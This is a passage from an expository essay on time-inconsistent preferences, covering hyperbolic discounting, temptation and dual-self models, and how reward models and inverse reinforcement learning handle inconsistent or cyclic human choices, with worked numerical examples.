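Here u₀ is today's utility, δ is an ordinary exponential discount factor, and β, which is below 1, reduces the weight of everything after today. The relative weights of any two future days stay the same while both are in the future, so a person's preference between them can reverse only when one of them becomes today.

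The consequences depend on whether people foresee this. A *naive* person expects to follow their current plan, while a *sophisticated* one knows they will be tempted to drop it. Suppose both have to do an unpleasant job by Thursday. Doing it on Monday would reduce their utility by 10 units, on Tuesday by 13, on Wednesday by 18 and on Thursday by 28. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1. On Sunday, both want to do it on Monday.

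On Monday, the naive person compares a cost of 10 for doing the job now with 0.5 × 13 = 6.5 for doing it on Tuesday, and puts it off. They put it off again on Tuesday, when they compare 13 with 9, and on Wednesday, when they compare 18 with 14. They end up doing it on Thursday at a cost of 28, although on Monday they planned to do it on Tuesday.

The sophisticated person works backwards. They know they would put the job off on Wednesday, so waiting on Tuesday means waiting until Thursday, which on Tuesday feels like a disutility of 14. Doing it on Tuesday has a disutility of 13, so they do it then. On Monday they can safely leave it for a day, because they know they will do it on Tuesday.

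Strotz called this *consistent planning*, in which the person picks the best plan among those they will actually carry out. He also described *precommitment*, in which a person restricts their later options. On Sunday, the sophisticated person would accept a binding appointment for Monday even if it raised the cost of doing the job that day from 10 to 12, while the naive person would see no point in it. Strotz's examples of precommitment included Christmas savings clubs that paid little interest, and his own choice to spread his nine-month salary over twelve months. He thought people would precommit more often if they were more certain of their future tastes and opportunities.

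Sophistication doesn't always make people thriftier. Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that naive and sophisticated savers with logarithmic utility save the same amount.

### A separate utility function for each day

Strotz and Laibson model a person as a sequence of selves, each with its own utility function for that day's preferences about the rest of the person's life. We could combine these functions into one by adding the date of evaluation as a variable, but that wouldn't settle whether the person's preference on Sunday about Tuesday's lunch should prevail over their preference on Tuesday. Strotz concluded that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals", and compared the problem to brothers who take turns controlling a family estate.

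If every self could have any utility function, no pattern of choices would refute the theory. The standard version, with a fixed and known β, is more restrictive. In this version, a sophisticated person pays to remove an option only if they expect that they would otherwise choose it. If someone pays to have the burger taken off the menu even though they are certain they would order the soup, that is evidence against the standard version.

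### Temptation as a cost

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, explain such a person with preferences that never change. Like Kreps in his work on flexibility, they define utility over menus. The utility of a menu A is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where each maximum is over the options on the menu. The function u measures how good an option is when the person is committed to it, and v measures how tempting it is. At the table, the person chooses whatever maximises u + v. The cost of self-control is the gap between the v of the most tempting option and the v of the one they choose.

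Suppose soup has a u of 10 and a v of 0, and a burger has a u of 4 and a v of 3. A menu with only soup is worth 10, and one with only a burger is worth 4. When both are available, the person chooses soup because its u and v add up to 10, against 7 for the burger, but resisting the burger lowers the menu's value by 3, to 7. On Sunday they would therefore prefer a restaurant without burgers, even though they wouldn't order one. If the burger's v were 8, they would order it (12 against 10), and the menu would be worth only 4.

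One function over menus represents both Sunday's choice of restaurant and Tuesday's choice of lunch. We can also infer u and v from these choices, because u is the utility of a menu with one item, and the drop from 10 to 7 measures how much more tempting the burger is. The function also implies that the person is better off without the burger on the menu, which follows in a theory with many selves only if every self agrees.

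The formula requires a condition called *set betweenness*. If a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then a menu that combines the two must rank between them. A person violates it by preferring a menu of soup and burger to either one alone, which is natural if they don't know which they will want. They also violate it by liking the combined menu less than either one alone, perhaps because ordering a burger feels worse when they could have had soup. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* argues that the condition excludes plausible kinds of temptation.

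*Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* (Toussaert, 2018) tested these predictions with 120 subjects. They watched a changing number on a screen for up to an hour and reported it when prompted, for $2 per correct answer. The temptation was a sensational true story written by someone in the room. Subjects who read it were paid for only four of the five prompts. Before the task, subjects ranked three menus: no access to the story, certain access, and a free choice during the task.

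| Ranking | Subjects | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No access, then free choice, then certain access | 43 (36%) | Costly self-control |
| No access first, free choice and certain access tied | 3 (2.5%) | Standard present bias |
| Free choice first | 41 (34%) | Wanting flexibility |
| Free choice last, after no access and then certain access | 8 (7%) | Guilt |

People who thought they might give in could also report the first ranking, but nearly all of the 43 predicted they would resist. Only one of those who got the free choice read the story, compared with over 20% of the other subjects. When Toussaert asked the 43 to give up a little money or time to secure their first choice, 25 did so. These results count against the standard theory of selves, at least for a mild temptation. The subjects who wanted flexibility count against set betweenness, so neither theory accounts for all the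 subjects.

### One patient self and many impatient ones

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, instead divide a person into a patient long-run self, who lives through the whole period, and a series of short-run selves, who each care only about the present. Both kinds enjoy the same things in the present and differ only in whether they look ahead. At each step, the long-run self can change what the short-run self wants, though doing so lowers the present utility of both. The short-run self then acts.

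Fudenberg and Levine proved that this apparent contest has the same solutions as a problem in which a single decision maker maximises a discounted sum of enjoyment minus the cost of self-control. One utility function therefore represents a lifetime of choices. In the basic version of the model, preferences over menus satisfy Gul and Pesendorfer's conditions.

Fudenberg and Levine thought these conditions too strict, partly because of experiments on mental load. In a 1999 study, Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin asked people to choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad while remembering a number. When the desserts were in front of them, 63% of people remembering seven digits chose the cake, compared with 41% of those remembering two. If self-control uses the same limited resource as memory, each additional bit of self-control may be harder to exert than the last.

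Adding an option to a menu can then change which of the other options a person chooses. Suppose soup, a sandwich and a burger have long-run values of 10, 7 and 4, and immediate appeal of 0, 2 and 4. Suppose also that self-control lowers an option's value by half the square of the appeal the person gives up. Without the burger, soup is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and the sandwich 7, so the person chooses soup. With the burger on the menu, soup is worth 10 − 8 = 2, the sandwich 7 − 2 = 5 and the burger 4, so they choose the sandwich. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, adding the burger could never switch someone from soup to the sandwich, because it would lower the value of both by the same amount.

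In the dual-self model, temptation arises only in the present, so choosing between two distant rewards should need almost no self-control. The hyperbolic discounter from earlier doesn't fit this, because they prefer 50 in five days to 100 in 35 days (discounted values of 40 and 36.4) but don't prefer 50 in 60 days to 100 in 90, although neither choice offers anything today. Laibson's formula can't produce this reversal either if its periods are days. Both models could accommodate it if "the present" lasted a week or more, but then the prediction depends on how the theorist divides up time. *Timing and Self-Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) found that their standard model is too sensitive to the timing of decisions, and that the problem disappears if the short-run self looks a little way ahead.

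### When a changed choice isn't inconsistent

All these theories assume that people depart from their plans without learning anything new, which is hard to establish. In 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack a week in advance, and about half chose a healthy one. When they unexpectedly got a chance to change their choice, only about 20% wanted the healthy snack. Economists often cite this result as an example of time inconsistency.

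Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that a perfectly consistent person could plan to eat a healthy snack and then usually choose an unhealthy one. Suppose that when the day comes, the person has an 80% chance of preferring the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility, and a 20% chance of feeling so full that they prefer the healthy one by 5. A week before, they don't know which it will be. The healthy snack's expected utility is higher by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, so they plan to have it, but they switch four times out of five.

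Their main theorem covers options that lie along a scale, such as how much work to do on the first of two days, when people have a favourite point and like options less the further they are from it. If we observe someone's full ranking in advance and how often they hold each ranking later, we can rule out that they are a consistent expected-utility maximiser only if the order of some pair of options *always* reverses. If there is even a small chance that the person will still favour the original plan, the utility at stake in that case could be large enough to justify the plan.

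This result shows only what is possible, and the explanation becomes less plausible the more often people switch. If people dropped a plan 99% of the time, they would have to care over 99 times as much about the remaining 1% of cases. But the information problem also affects ordinary data. In one example from Strack and Taubinsky, a person plans to divide a task equally between two days, but does 45% of it on average when the first day comes. Different assumptions about what the person learned, and about how quickly extra work becomes more unpleasant, all fit the data exactly. They yield estimates of β from 0.15, which is extreme impatience, to 8.17, which would mean caring far more about the future than the present.

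Researchers can do better if they can measure preferences against something the news doesn't affect, such as money that arrives in the distant future. They can then ask, before and after the news, how much of this money a person would give up to get one snack rather than the other. Choices about commitment also provide evidence, because a consistent expected-utility maximiser never gains by removing options. In the snack example, committing to the healthy snack is worth 0.8 less than keeping both options open, because the person could take the unhealthy one whenever they preferred it. Strack and Taubinsky therefore accept that signing a commitment contract is evidence against consistency. But it doesn't show how large β is, and people may also commit to avoid the effort of resisting temptation.

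### Three questions about waiting a week

The example of 50 and 100 has a gap too. The person answered both questions today, so their answers show what they now think about two different delays. They don't show what the person will want in 60 days. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that are easy to confuse:

- *Stationarity* means that adding the same delay to two payments doesn't change how a person ranks them today.
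- *Time invariance* means that the person ranks payments at given delays the same way whatever the date on which we ask.
- *Time consistency* means that the person ranks payments on two particular dates the same way whenever we ask.

Halevy measured all three properties with economics students in Vancouver. Each student chose between $100 and various amounts, from $99 to $110, a week later. The smallest amount they would wait for measures their impatience. He first measured this for $100 that day, and then, on the same day, for $100 in four weeks. Four weeks later, he measured it again for $100 on that day. If the first two figures match, the student's preferences are stationary. If the first and third match, they are time-invariant, and if the second and third match, they are time-consistent. Any two of the properties therefore imply the third.

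| Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent | Students (of 117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 41 |
| no | yes | no | 12 |
| yes | no | no | 25 |
| no | no | yes | 15 |
| no | no | no | 24 |

The hyperbolic discounter belongs in the second row, but only 3 of the 12 students in that row were more impatient about today than about four weeks ahead. Overall, 56 students (48%) were time-consistent, or 60% if we ignore differences of a dollar. Of the 61 who were not, 25 had stationary preferences, so questioning them only once would not have revealed their inconsistency. A second experiment with 59 students gave similar results.

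Many of the changes may have ordinary causes. A student who doesn't trust the experimenter to return may want the money today but be willing to wait from week four to week five, and still be willing when week four arrives. A student who has run out of cash by then may no longer be willing to wait. Of the 37 who became more impatient when week four arrived, 18 had refused every delayed offer in one of the "today" lists, which could mean they needed cash. For them, running out of cash may have been the kind of new information that Strack and Taubinsky describe.

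Money isn't the same as consumption, since people can save or borrow it. Halevy cites an experiment by Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger that found inconsistent preferences about unpleasant work but not about money, though he suspects differences in their procedure explain this.

Schwarz's wine example shows why violating stationarity needn't be a fault. A person can want wine on day 10 in particular, so their preference changes if all the options are moved by a few days. They can still agree with their future self about having wine on day 10. Strotz's example of birthday champagne works the same way.

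### Hunger as part of the outcome

The dieter may also want the burger simply because they are hungry on Tuesday. This case illustrates van Gelder's first two complaints, that utility theories don't explain where utilities come from or why they change.

In Townsend's motivational oscillatory theory, van Gelder's example, hunger grows while an animal isn't eating. A hungry animal wants food more, especially when food is close, so it moves towards it. As it gets closer, it begins to eat, which reduces its hunger. Its desire for food then fades, and it stops eating until it gets hungry again. Differential equations describe how quickly each quantity changes, given the current values of the others, so the model produces regular meals without calculating the utility of any meal.

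A utility function can produce much the same cycle. In 2014, the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a *homeostatic* model, in which an action is rewarding if it moves the body closer to its ideal state. A *drive*, D, grows with the body's distance from that state, and the reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

Suppose the only bodily quantity is energy, and the drive is the square of the energy deficit. A burger provides 4 units of energy and soup provides 2.

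| Deficit before eating | Reward for burger | Reward for soup |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 − 4 = 32 | 36 − 16 = 20 |
| 3 | 9 − 1 = 8 | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| 2 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| 1 | 1 − 9 = −8 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

A person prefers a burger to soup when hungry and prefers the soup when only slightly hungry. Their preference reverses as their hunger changes, but the function that assigns rewards to meals and bodily states stays the same.

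One might worry that this person should starve themselves to enjoy the next meal more. Keramati and Gutkin proved that this doesn't pay if the person discounts future rewards exponentially. If D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives at successive moments, and γ is the discount, the total reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

To maximise the total, the person has to minimise the discounted sum of future drives. Getting hungrier brings a negative reward first, and the later meal doesn't make up for it.

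The model also allows for learning. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature, and rats that regularly receive it after a signal learn to warm up in advance. A simple thermostat would do nothing at the signal because the rat's temperature is still normal, but a learner that expects a drop can act early to reduce it.

In this model, the utility of a meal comes from the body's needs and changes as they change. This answers part of each complaint with the kind of function van Gelder thought too static. But the model still takes the ideal state as given, and it isn't clear what deficit a holiday in Rome would reduce. Eliasmith objected that Townsend's theory models decisions about when to eat, and the same objection applies here.

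Hunger alone does not make the dieter time-inconsistent either. If they had known on Sunday that their deficit on Tuesday would be 6, the same function would have ranked the burger above the soup. It ranks the soup higher only if they expect a smaller deficit. People may underestimate their future hunger because they are full when they imagine Tuesday's lunch. A theorist could then explain the broken plan by a bad forecast, without hyperbolic discounting or a second self. If this explanation is right, dieters who plan while hungry will more often plan for the burger and keep to that plan.

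### Choosing for a later self

Hunger changes preferences temporarily, but a change of career, religion or home can permanently alter what a person values. Suppose a city dweller is thinking of moving to the country. They currently rate city life at 8 and country life at 5. In ten years, they expect to rate city life at 7 if they stay, or country life at 9 if they move. They now want to stay, but if they moved, they would later be glad they moved.

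In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should maximise the expected value of a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. If the present and later selves in the example get equal weight, staying is worth (8 + 7)/2 = 7.5 and moving is worth (5 + 9)/2 = 7, so the person should stay. If the later self gets more than 60% of the weight, they should move.

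One objection is that the two selves' ratings may not be comparable. The unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so we can double the later self's ratings without changing anyone's preferences. But staying is then worth (8 + 14)/2 = 11 and moving is worth (5 + 18)/2 = 11.5, so the advice switches from staying to moving. Strotz raised the same worry when he wrote that dividing a person into selves brings in the familiar problems of comparing utilities between people. Pettigrew believes that we can make such comparisons between the selves of one person, and they do seem easier than comparisons between strangers, because the selves share a body, many memories and usually many tastes. But a rough comparison is not enough when the options are as close as 7.5 and 7.

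If the present self always gets extra weight, the average changes as time passes, and the person may abandon a plan that an earlier average recommended, much as Strotz's planner does. Giving each self a fixed weight would prevent this, but then a fifty-year-old might have to turn down a job they want because they would have hated it at thirty.

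## How do preference models learned from choices treat inconsistent people?

The theorists in the earlier sections mostly started from a utility function and worked out what a person would choose. Machine learning researchers often start from people's choices and fit the function that best explains them. Companies that build chatbots do this on a large scale. They show annotators two answers to the same question, record which one each annotator prefers, and train the chatbot to give answers like the preferred ones. Annotators waver and contradict themselves, and the usual fitting methods treat this as noise.

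### Fitting a reward model

A reward model gives each answer x a score, r(x). Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, which puts these scores into the logistic rule in place of utilities. They choose the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If annotators preferred x to y in seven comparisons out of ten, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. A neural network computes the scores from the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared. Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. Newer methods change this last step, but *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) points out that they still assume a single reward behind everyone's choices.

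A Bradley-Terry model can represent ordinary wavering, with a 70–30 split as a moderate difference in score and a 50–50 split as no difference, but it cannot represent a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and all three pairs come up equally often. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins must equal its actual wins, because otherwise slightly raising or lowering its score would make the data more probable. A wins 70% of the time against B and 30% against C, or half the time overall, and so do B and C. Only equal scores match these totals, so the best-fitting model predicts 50% for every pair.

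More data won't improve the fit. A forecaster who knew the three true rates would be right 70% of the time, while the fitted model is right only 50% of the time. The fitted scores are the same as they would be for someone who chose by tossing a coin. Shifting moods don't explain the cycle, because no mixture of consistent rankings could produce it. The rates violate the triangle inequality, since 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1, which exceeds the limit of 1.

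### How often people contradict themselves

In 2023, Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues had annotators label the same texts twice in four language tasks, and about a quarter of the labels changed. In 2024, Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the questions in ten sessions over two weeks. In the controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average.

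Rates like these limit how well any model can predict a single label. Suppose a quarter of labels change when annotators label the same items again. If every item is equally hard, each annotator gives their more usual answer 85% of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15 is about a quarter), and no model can match more than 85% of the labels. If annotators choose at random between two labels on half the items and always give the same answer on the rest, a quarter of the labels still change, but the limit is 75%. We can't tell which case applies from the overall rate of change alone.

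Developers often can't measure even that rate, because large datasets tend to be anonymous or contain few comparisons per person. An annotator who contradicts themselves then looks the same as two annotators who disagree. Majorities can also form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent. If three annotators each hold one of the three rankings that Jim's adviser had on different days, each answer loses to another by two votes to one.

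Echenique and colleagues describe another problem with pooling. When annotators have different utilities, a Bradley-Terry fit recovers the *Borda* ranking, which orders answers by how often annotators choose them over other answers, not by average utility. Suppose 60% of annotators value x at 2 units more than y, and the other 40% value x at 5 units less than y. Under the logistic rule, they choose x 53% of the time overall, so x gets the higher score even though y's average utility is 0.8 units higher.

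The same arithmetic applies to one person who is in the first mood on 60% of days and the second on the rest. A reward model would favour the option this person usually picks, even though the other would benefit them more on average. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that choices alone show which option a person prefers but not how strongly. Both groups of researchers therefore also use decision times as a clue to the strength of a preference.

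### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning extends this approach to behaviour that unfolds over many steps, such as a walk through a city. The researcher assumes that the person collects rewards along the way, and looks for rewards that would explain the route. In the most common version, *Boltzmann rationality*, the chance of taking action a in situation s is proportional to

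e^(βQ(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the reward for a plus the most the person could expect to collect afterwards, and β measures how reliably they take better actions.

Random mistakes can help the researcher because their frequency shows how large the utility gap between two options is relative to the noise, whereas perfect choices show only which option is better. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves a related result about someone who is still learning what to do. If all we know is that their average loss from mistakes shrinks to zero, we can in general infer only their preferred action in each situation. If they follow the Boltzmann rule, we can also bound the error in our estimates of the rewards. But this rule is a strange model of human limitations, because a person who followed it exactly would have to know the true value of every action and still sometimes choose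 a worse one.

Systematic mistakes distort the inferred preferences more than random ones do. Under the Boltzmann rule, someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit will appear to like smoking. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. We would naturally conclude that the student underestimated the work, but a model that allows only random error can't distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

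### Modelling the mistake

One remedy is to include the mistake in the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for people who discount the future hyperbolically. In its example, Alice sets off along the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another doughnut shop was closer to where she started, so her route makes little sense whichever food she prefers.

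Suppose a doughnut gives Alice 10 units of utility when she reaches the doughnut shop and −10 one step later, while the café gives her 4 units on arrival and 4 more a step later. She divides any utility that is d steps away by 1 + d. At the start, the shop is three steps away and the café five, so the doughnut is worth 10/4 − 10/5 = 0.5 and the café 4/6 + 4/7 = 1.24. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 10 − 10/2 = 5 and the café, two steps further on, is worth 4/3 + 4/4 = 2.33. If she is naive about her discounting, she will set out for the café but stop for a doughnut on the way. A sophisticated person with the same tastes, whom Evans and colleagues call Beth, takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

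The program works backwards from Alice's route by computing how probable her steps would be under many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount rates, noise levels and degrees of self-knowledge. It infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, but not so much more that she would have walked past the shop.

Evans and colleagues then gave the program three walks by one person, two ending at a doughnut shop and one taking the long way to the café. The program inferred a 0.59 probability that the person preferred the café. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% thought the person preferred the café, but the reported margin of error was 7 points, so this was not a clear majority. The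 comparison also shows only that the program's inference matched people's guesses, since the walker was imaginary and had no true preference to check against.

*Human irrationality* (2021) argues that a biased person's choices can reveal more about their preferences than a rational person's. In the doughnut example, a consistent person who walks straight to the café shows only that they prefer it. Beth's detour shows both that she prefers the café and that the doughnuts tempt her.

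Other researchers have modelled limits on planning. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) describes people who make a plan, act on it and revise it as they go, so an observer can infer a goal from a plan that failed. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models limited memory in a similar way. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer a person's goal together with how far ahead they search. In their example, someone in a maze goes to an orange star instead of a blue one when both are easy to find, but settles for blue when the route to orange is harder to find, even if it isn't any longer. The Boltzmann rule can't explain this change, because it depends on what the options are worth and ignores how hard that is to work out.

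In a test with simulated walkers who looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead, a model that inferred how far each walker looked predicted 44% of moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. Its estimates of how far they looked were almost exact. The test favoured the model because the walkers planned in just the way it assumed. On human data from chess and a colour-description game, the model matched or beat the Boltzmann version, and the search budgets it inferred were correlated with the players' skill.

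In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let how far ahead a person plans vary from moment to moment. They recorded 52 people guiding a pedestrian across simulated roads, and reanalysed data from 47 people overtaking cars in a driving game. On rounds held out of training, their model correctly predicted 65% of the pedestrian moves, compared with 55% for a standard model, and 72% of the driving moves, compared with 63%. The rewards it inferred were consistent with the standard model's, so the improvement seems to come from modelling planning better, not from inferring different preferences.

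Even a detailed model may leave the cause of a choice unclear. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies such methods to the choices of AI systems, treats discounting the future and failing to consider it as separate mechanisms. But an agent that gives future consequences no weight behaves exactly like one that plans a single step ahead. Researchers can tell the two mechanisms apart only if the agent looks further ahead on some decisions than on others.

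### Can behaviour alone separate preferences from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that people's preferences and mistakes can't both be learned from data without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

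Someone who always takes bet A might be trying to get the most money and succeeding. They might also want to lose money but always do the opposite of what they want. Or they might have no preferences, and their planner, the process that turns preferences into choices, might pick A whatever the rewards. All three explanations produce the same behaviour, and any reward function can fit that behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because each new choice fits all of the explanations equally well.

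Preferring simple explanations does little to rule out the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The program for the simplest explanation that fits needs only a short addition to compute the person's behaviour, and another to turn this behaviour into the trivial reward of ones and zeros, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This trivial explanation is therefore nearly as simple as the simplest one. Putting a minus sign in front of both the true rewards and the true planner also makes the program only slightly longer, but it reverses every preference.

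They also argue, without a full proof, that the true explanation is probably much more complex than the trivial ones, because it has to record how strongly each bias affects each decision. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a correct explanation would have to include that difference. If so, a preference for simplicity would favor the trivial explanations over the true one.

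The proof doesn't rule out knowing what people want. People infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as a reasonable attempt to achieve them. Asking people directly doesn't avoid the problem, because their judgements of their own values and rationality change with the wording and order of the questions.

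Shah and colleagues tested two sets of assumptions that might be enough to infer a biased person's rewards. Both sets assume that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The first adds that the person plans fairly well, and the second adds that the observer already knows the rewards in some of the tasks. They simulated people with various biases moving around small grids, and trained a neural network to imitate the planning. They measured how much of the available reward someone could collect by acting on the inferred rewards. Assuming a perfect planner gave 67% on average, and assuming a Boltzmann planner gave 80%. Learning the planner gave 86% with the first set of assumptions and 90% with the second.

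When the first version was tried without starting the network off as a competent planner, it captured only about 3% of the reward but predicted behaviour better. When the simulated person was a perfect planner, this version predicted 72% of their moves in new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started from competent planning. So a model can predict what a person will do quite well and still be useless for working out what they want.

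The learned planners also made planning errors. When the observed agent planned perfectly, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98% of the reward and the neural networks about 86%, so the networks' errors offset much of the benefit of their flexibility. Shah and colleagues concluded that researchers would need a compromise between learning biases and assuming them. The later models of limited planning make such a compromise by assuming the kind of limitation and learning only its size.

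Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more general assumption, that people use their limited time and memory sensibly. This would rule out someone who does the opposite of what they want, since it would be odd to plan carefully and then reverse the result. It also gives more weight to choices that a person has thought about for longer. But this assumption is itself normative, so it supplies what Armstrong and Mindermann said was missing rather than refuting them. They had considered a similar idea and thought it extremely difficult to apply.

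### The gym membership

Even if we know exactly how someone plans, their behaviour may not reveal their preferences. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a person who can buy a gym membership (−1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefits (+30). Going home at any point is worth 0. A reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value.

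Beforehand, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worth doing. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. A naive person therefore buys the membership and doesn't use it, and a sophisticated person doesn't buy it. Someone who could stick to their original plan would buy it and exercise.

Suppose we see someone buy a membership and go home, and we know that they are naive and how steeply they discount. They may have the rewards just described, or they may like owning a membership (+1), mildly dislike exercise (−1) and get no benefit from it later. Either way, buying is worth 1 in advance, exercising is worth −1 once they have the membership, and going home is worth 0. A Boltzmann version of this person would therefore choose with the same probabilities under either set of rewards. But without discounting, exercising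 would be worth 14 under the first set and −1 under the second, so an assistant that urged them to exercise would help them in the first case and annoy them in the second.

Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity is very common. Unless the person weighs the next step against the present exactly as the exponential discounter does, in nearly every environment some other set of rewards would lead the person to behave the same way but an exponential discounter to behave differently. Unlimited data from the same environment doesn't help, but changing the environment can help in this example. If the gym offered a membership that didn't allow exercise, only the second person would buy it.

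### Doing without a single score

A Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A *pairwise preference model* instead takes both answers as input and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first to the second. The only requirement is that this probability and the one for the reverse order add up to 1.

A version published in 2025 by Yifan Zhang and colleagues gives each answer several numbers, which can be treated as a position. For example, A, B and C could be spaced evenly around a circle of radius 0.99, with the advantage of one answer over another equal to the square of the radius times the sine of the angle from the first to the second. The angles from A to B, B to C and C to A are all 120 degrees, so each advantage is 0.98 × 0.87 = 0.85. The logistic rule converts this to a 70% preference for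 A over B, B over C and C over A, so the model reproduces the whole cycle.

Any Bradley-Terry model does no better than guessing on cyclic preferences. Zhang and colleagues reported that their model also did better than a Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. RewardBench mostly checks whether a model prefers a good answer to a clearly worse one, so it doesn't show how often annotators have cyclic preferences. A pairwise model also can't represent some kinds of inconsistency, such as when a decoy changes the choice between two answers, because it compares only two answers at a time.

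A chatbot developer has to decide what the chatbot should say even when every answer loses to some other answer. In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed *Nash learning from human feedback*, a method for finding a mixture of answers that no other answer or mixture beats more than half the time. For the 70% cycle, the mixture gives each answer a third of the time. In another cycle, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%. A has the most wins overall, so a Bradley-Terry model scores it highest, although people prefer C to it. The Nash mixture gives A with probability 2/7, B with 1/7 and C with 4/7, and each answer wins exactly half the time against this mixture.

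This makes sense for a group of people. Echenique and colleagues cite work showing that Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee when people's utilities differ. It is less clearly right for one person with cyclic preferences. They might be glad to get different answers on different days, as some of Agranov and Ortoleva's students were glad to mix lotteries, or they might want help making up their mind.

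### Predicting choices without utilities

A more radical approach is to predict choices without inferring preferences. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a large language model further trained on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. Given a description of the task and what a person has done so far, Centaur predicts what they will do next. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did.

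This method doesn't require people to be consistent. If people tend to switch after a loss, repeat themselves when bored or are swayed by decoy options, Centaur can learn to predict these patterns without having to classify them as preferences or errors.

Critics have questioned whether Centaur's predictions reflect how people think. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could repeat strings of digits far longer than the seven or so that people usually manage, which suggests that it doesn't share human limits on memory. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the task instructions, or replaced them with an order to give the same response every time. Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. It may therefore rely partly on patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one, rather than on how people understand the task.

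Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to help explain people's choices. In one experiment, they looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but a simple strategy didn't, and used those cases to improve the strategy until it predicted about as well as Centaur. The improved strategy offered an explanation that Centaur itself didn't. Van Gelder's complaint about deliberation still stands, because correctly predicting that someone will take A doesn't describe what they went through before taking it. The simulated grids also showed that a model can predict someone's actions better while estimating what they want much worse.

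### Preferences made from reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think all these models wrongly assume that choices reveal preferences people already have. In their view, people construct a preference when they need one, out of reasons such as a film being funny or a job being useful. They propose modelling this in three stages: a person evaluates the options under each relevant concept, weighs the evaluations against each other as far as possible, and then decides.

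This account fits the person whose preferences between flats formed a cycle because they counted advantages in rent, light and distance from work. If a new lighting system made all three flats equally bright, flat Y would still beat Z on both rent and distance, but X and Y would each have one advantage over the other, as would Z and X, so the cycle would disappear. A model that records the person's reasons predicts this, while a pairwise model that had learned only the three original preferences would still predict the cycle.

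The account also allows that weighing may not settle which option is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a choice between staying in a democratic country at risk of severe poverty and moving to a materially secure country without political freedom. Someone may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good. If so, a small improvement to one needn't settle the choice, just as ten extra dollars didn't settle the choice between Rome and the beach. A reward model can't represent this, because if the person picks each option half the time, it gives both the same score, and any improvement to one then makes that one score higher.

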